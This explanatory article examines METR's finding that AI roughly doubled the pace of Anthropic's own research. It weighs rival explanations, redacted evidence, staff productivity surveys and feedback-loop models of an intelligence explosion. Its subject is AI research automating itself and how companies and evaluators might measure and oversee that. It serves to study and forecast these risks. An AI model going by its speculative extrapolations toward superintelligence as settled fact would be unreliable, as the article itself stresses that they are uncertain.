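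The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting one kind of line to one set of scores. When METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though most versions came out near 2, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anthropic had calculated a speed-up of about 1.7 shortly before, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October.

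METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. The published figure is the view of most of the team, as some still disagreed at the end.

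It also applies only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR lists this as one reason it may have overstated the acceleration, since research often involves problems with no clear right answer. Naam cites data from inside Google and OpenAI indicating that AI does much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest, and complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. But METR also notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated AI's effect on the real world. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

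### Where the speed-up came from

METR is confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute does not explain why the scores began rising faster, though more compute would be the simplest explanation. Training compute grew throughout, but its growth did not speed up when the rise in scores did, so it can explain a steady rise but not a steeper one.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, not 80 percent of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the increase, and so made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The AI Futures Project used the same figure when it revised its forecasts in November.

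Some of the reasons for the 80 percent are public. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work, and one said they found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Rodriguez adds that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. But staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than working on its own.

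METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives a reason to doubt this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at tasks) to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were still too weak to have caused that change, yet the faster pace continued. Anthropic's scores showed no such break in 2024. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the late 2025 break may be the same change in training methods, reaching Anthropic a year later.

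This rival explanation is serious because it accounts for both the size and the persistence of the speed-up without any help from AI. Figures Anthropic published on 4 December make it more plausible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on AECI and GPT-4o only 127, as the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates Anthropic's recent trend at about 29 points a year, which makes its earlier trend about 15. The step from GPT-4o to o1 therefore equalled about a year of Anthropic's earlier progress, and it came from what OpenAI did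 after pretraining.

The timing does not show which explanation is right, since capable coding agents and large-scale reinforcement learning could have arrived at Anthropic together. Both explanations could also be true, because reinforcement learning may have made Claude good enough at coding to speed up the research that followed. In that case, the share due to AI should have grown during 2026, and METR believes it did.

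Toby Ord disputes the slope. Claude Mythos, released in the spring of 2026, came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Ord argues that, allowing for such a jump, scores have since risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. METR had considered and rejected a jump with no change in slope. The dispute is therefore about how much the pace increased, and the estimate depends a good deal on how one treats the first Mythos model.

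Outsiders have little evidence for estimating how large that run was. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, gives a speculative estimate of about 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. It warns that the leap might be temporary if this was above the company's usual trend. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. Mythos may have been an exception, but the disclosure shows that outside estimates can be far off.

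METR also got a figure of 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals from an unusually slow start, or its earlier scores may have understated its progress, either of which would inflate the comparison. Alternatively, competitors may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability appears above, tested the result with public data. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but was convinced by it.

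### A finding that outsiders cannot repeat

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

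Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR was studying. The information is also commercially valuable.

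Both reasons may be good, but they do not make the finding easier to test. After Eddington's 1919 expedition, other astronomers could photograph the next eclipse and measure the deflection of starlight again. An economist who doubts METR's figure of 80 percent cannot redo the calculation or check its steps for errors. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the AECI trend was the main part of the case that Anthropic had left visible, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. If so, critics have been attacking the evidence they can see, and discrediting it would not refute the conclusion.

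Anthropic's August risk report shows how a public statement can omit private evidence. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

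METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may already have crossed its own warning threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. "Less than 2" and "1.97" are both accurate, but they would give most readers different impressions. In August Anthropic had understated its progress, although a company preparing to sell shares to the public might be expected to exaggerate it. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing such a sale.

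Outside evaluators could replicate METR's result without the underlying records being published. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. If a second group worked from the same records, without first seeing METR's answer, and also attributed most of the acceleration to AI, outsiders would have much better grounds for accepting the figure. This would still be weaker evidence than open data, since both groups might share a mistaken assumption.

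The report therefore only partly meets Sumpter's 2013 standard. Outsiders can partly check the change in the trend, which Nostalgebraist notes shows up in Epoch AI's ordinary index, without internal models. The claim that AI caused the change matters more for the intelligence explosion argument and is much harder to check.

### Asking people how much faster they work

The largest productivity figures are employees' own estimates. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

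METR had run an experiment in 2025 that gave it reason to be wary. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), 16 experienced programmers each listed real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. But the tasks on which they could use AI took 19 percent longer than the others.

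The slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, and 16 programmers working on code they knew very well are not typical of the profession. Their misjudgement is the more lasting result. They had just done the work themselves and still thought AI had made them faster.

Later surveys have to be read with that in mind. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Their median estimate for speed was three times, which METR expects to overstate the gain in value. A programmer who finishes a minor feature in a third of the time may just add more minor features. The respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when programmers were using models like those in the trial. The trial studied a different group and used a different measure, so it does not contradict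 this estimate, but it gives reason to suspect that the estimate is too high.

METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report. The reviewers thought the sample was too small, the survey poorly worded and the questions too coarse for the results to be much help in judging the level of risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain. It argued that such a gain would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including the hours spent in meetings and thinking. It considered this very unlikely, but said that advanced AI should be expected much sooner if it were true.

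Counts of code don't rely on engineers' assessments of their own productivity, but they can overstate it. Anthropic found that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what the figure implied for research. If each line was worth as much as before, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The most obvious objection is to the assumption about the value of a line, since an engineer who no longer has to type code may accept a longer program that does the same job.

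AI can speed up individuals' work much more than it speeds up the company as a whole. Suppose AI makes 55 percent of the work that goes into a new model 12 times as fast and does nothing for the rest. A project that used to take 100 days then takes about 50, with 45 for the unchanged work and about 5 for the work AI speeds up, so the pace has doubled. The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 could therefore both be right, although the poll is poor evidence that they are.

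Even if AI did the 55 percent instantly, the project would still take 45 days. To triple the pace rather than double it, AI would therefore have to take over work that people still do, such as choosing which experiments are worth running and deciding what the results mean. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

### One doubling, three explanations

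The finding that AI speeds up AI research is strong evidence against the view that it never would. But a doubled pace is consistent with both the early stage of a self-sustaining feedback loop and a much weaker loop that would stay at that pace permanently.

Suppose people and new hardware alone would produce one unit of progress in each round of the loop, and each unit speeds up research enough to add k more units in the next round. As with water vapour feedback, the pace settles at 1/(1 − k) units per round if k is below 1 (2 units if k is 0.5) and keeps rising if k is 1 or more. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which a change in training methods doubles the pace once, without feedback.

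| Pace of progress | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak loop, k = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Self-sustaining loop, k = 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| One change of method, no feedback | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A company that measured a pace of about 2 could be in any of the three rows. It might have a weak loop that had nearly finished speeding up, a strong loop after a single round, or no loop at all.

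We can still estimate the loop's strength, k, from the measurement if we assume that the loop has already settled, though nobody knows whether it has. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, k is about 0.4. METR's wider range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and if AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, k is between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. The low estimate of k is about where Naam put it, and the high one is close to the central estimate of Cunningham and colleagues. All these values are below the threshold of 1.

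METR's measurement helps more in judging whether AI makes a real contribution than in judging whether the loop is self-sustaining. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a pace near 2 at this stage had a probability of 50 percent with a self-sustaining loop, 40 percent with a weak one and 5 percent if AI made no real contribution. The Bayes factor between the first and the last is 10, but between the two kinds of loop it is only 1.25. Someone considering only those two, who had given the self-sustaining loop a 10 percent chance, would raise it to about 12 percent. The result would settle the matter in favor of a self-sustaining loop only if a weak loop were much less likely to produce it.

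METR found no important bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress over the next 12 months. It also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further. If that continued, the pace would follow the second row of the table. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and is not confident in its assessment. The absence of a bottleneck within a year also does not mean that k is above 1, because a weak loop would keep producing rapid progress for that long too.

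Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, worked out what the stronger reading would imply. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The result depends almost entirely on that condition. With k at 0.5 and the same starting data, progress in the second year is about the same as in the first.

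### Observations that would tell them apart

The clearest test is to measure the pace again. By late 2027, Anthropic will have another year of models to measure. If the line on the index is still about twice as steep as the old one, the finding fits a weak loop or a single change of method. If it is four times as steep, it becomes very hard to argue that the loop has already settled. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) used a suitable procedure. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date, to four measures of AI capability. It then compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. The same comparison on data from 2027 could show whether a line with one bend or a curve that keeps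 getting steeper predicts the data better.

A steeper line would not by itself be enough evidence of a software loop, because companies are also buying more chips. The analyst has to subtract what growth in hardware and staff contributed. Suppose a company gains 30 points on Epoch's index in a year in which its training compute doubles twice. At 4.5 points per doubling, compute accounts for 9 of those points and leaves 21. The next year the company gains 40 points, but its training compute doubles five times, which accounts for 22.5 points and leaves 17.5. The total gain has risen by a third, while the part that could come from a software loop has fallen. A remainder that grew year after year with steady inputs would be very good evidence of a loop above the threshold.

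The rival explanations also make different predictions about what happens as reinforcement learning matures. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, makes the testable forecast that growth in time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. That growth had risen to about tenfold a year, from threefold before 2024. A company can raise spending on a new technique very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but not when it is already half. If Anthropic's pace drops as this happens, that will support nostalgebraist's explanation, while a pace that keeps rising will count against it.

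OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024 with reasoning models, so if coding agents greatly speed up AI research, their later arrival should have produced a second acceleration. Nostalgebraist sees only one in each company's scores. This is evidence against a large effect, unless OpenAI has used its agents less effectively or the effect has yet to show up in released models. METR could study OpenAI's internal models, as it did Anthropic's. If it found a second acceleration that no new training method explained, it would be hard to attribute that to anything but AI doing the research.

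Companies could also report their inputs. Anthropic's proposed measurements include the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The first would show whether AI is moving from assisting researchers to replacing them. It cannot measure k by itself, since the tasks still done by humans could delay everything else. Compute figures could help estimate the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues lacked.

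Kaplan's article shows the danger of relying on one measure. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies use pretraining loss to help set limits on their progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, so anyone who tracked only the loss would have missed the improvement. A feedback loop that worked mainly through better reinforcement learning could speed up without changing pretraining loss.

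Any of these results would be easier to interpret if people had said beforehand which values would be important. METR did something like this in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study published 14 months before METR finished its work at Anthropic. The study said that a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress might indicate truly transformative effects of AI on research. The doubling at Anthropic falls short of that, though METR would not find a threefold increase surprising.

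Anthropic has also committed itself to a threshold, but a less testable one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it had sustained without that help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

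Anthropic was therefore predicting further acceleration, by its own definition. Not waiting for proof is sensible, because benchmark scores reveal a speed-up only after the research that caused it. The company admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed one acceleration only afterwards. But it did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much faster it expected them to make progress, or by when. The prediction may be wise as a safety precaution, but it is nearly useless as a test of the intelligence explosion argument, because no result in 2027 would clearly show the prediction to be wrong.

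One of Kaplan's own proposals could produce better evidence. He suggests that companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. His purpose is safety, but the delay would work as an experiment if a company kept its staff, compute and older AI tools unchanged. If progress continued at the same pace during the wait and after researchers got the new model, the extra capability would be doing little for research, and k would be small. If progress sped up soon after each new model became available, and by more each time, the company would have measured the feedback directly.
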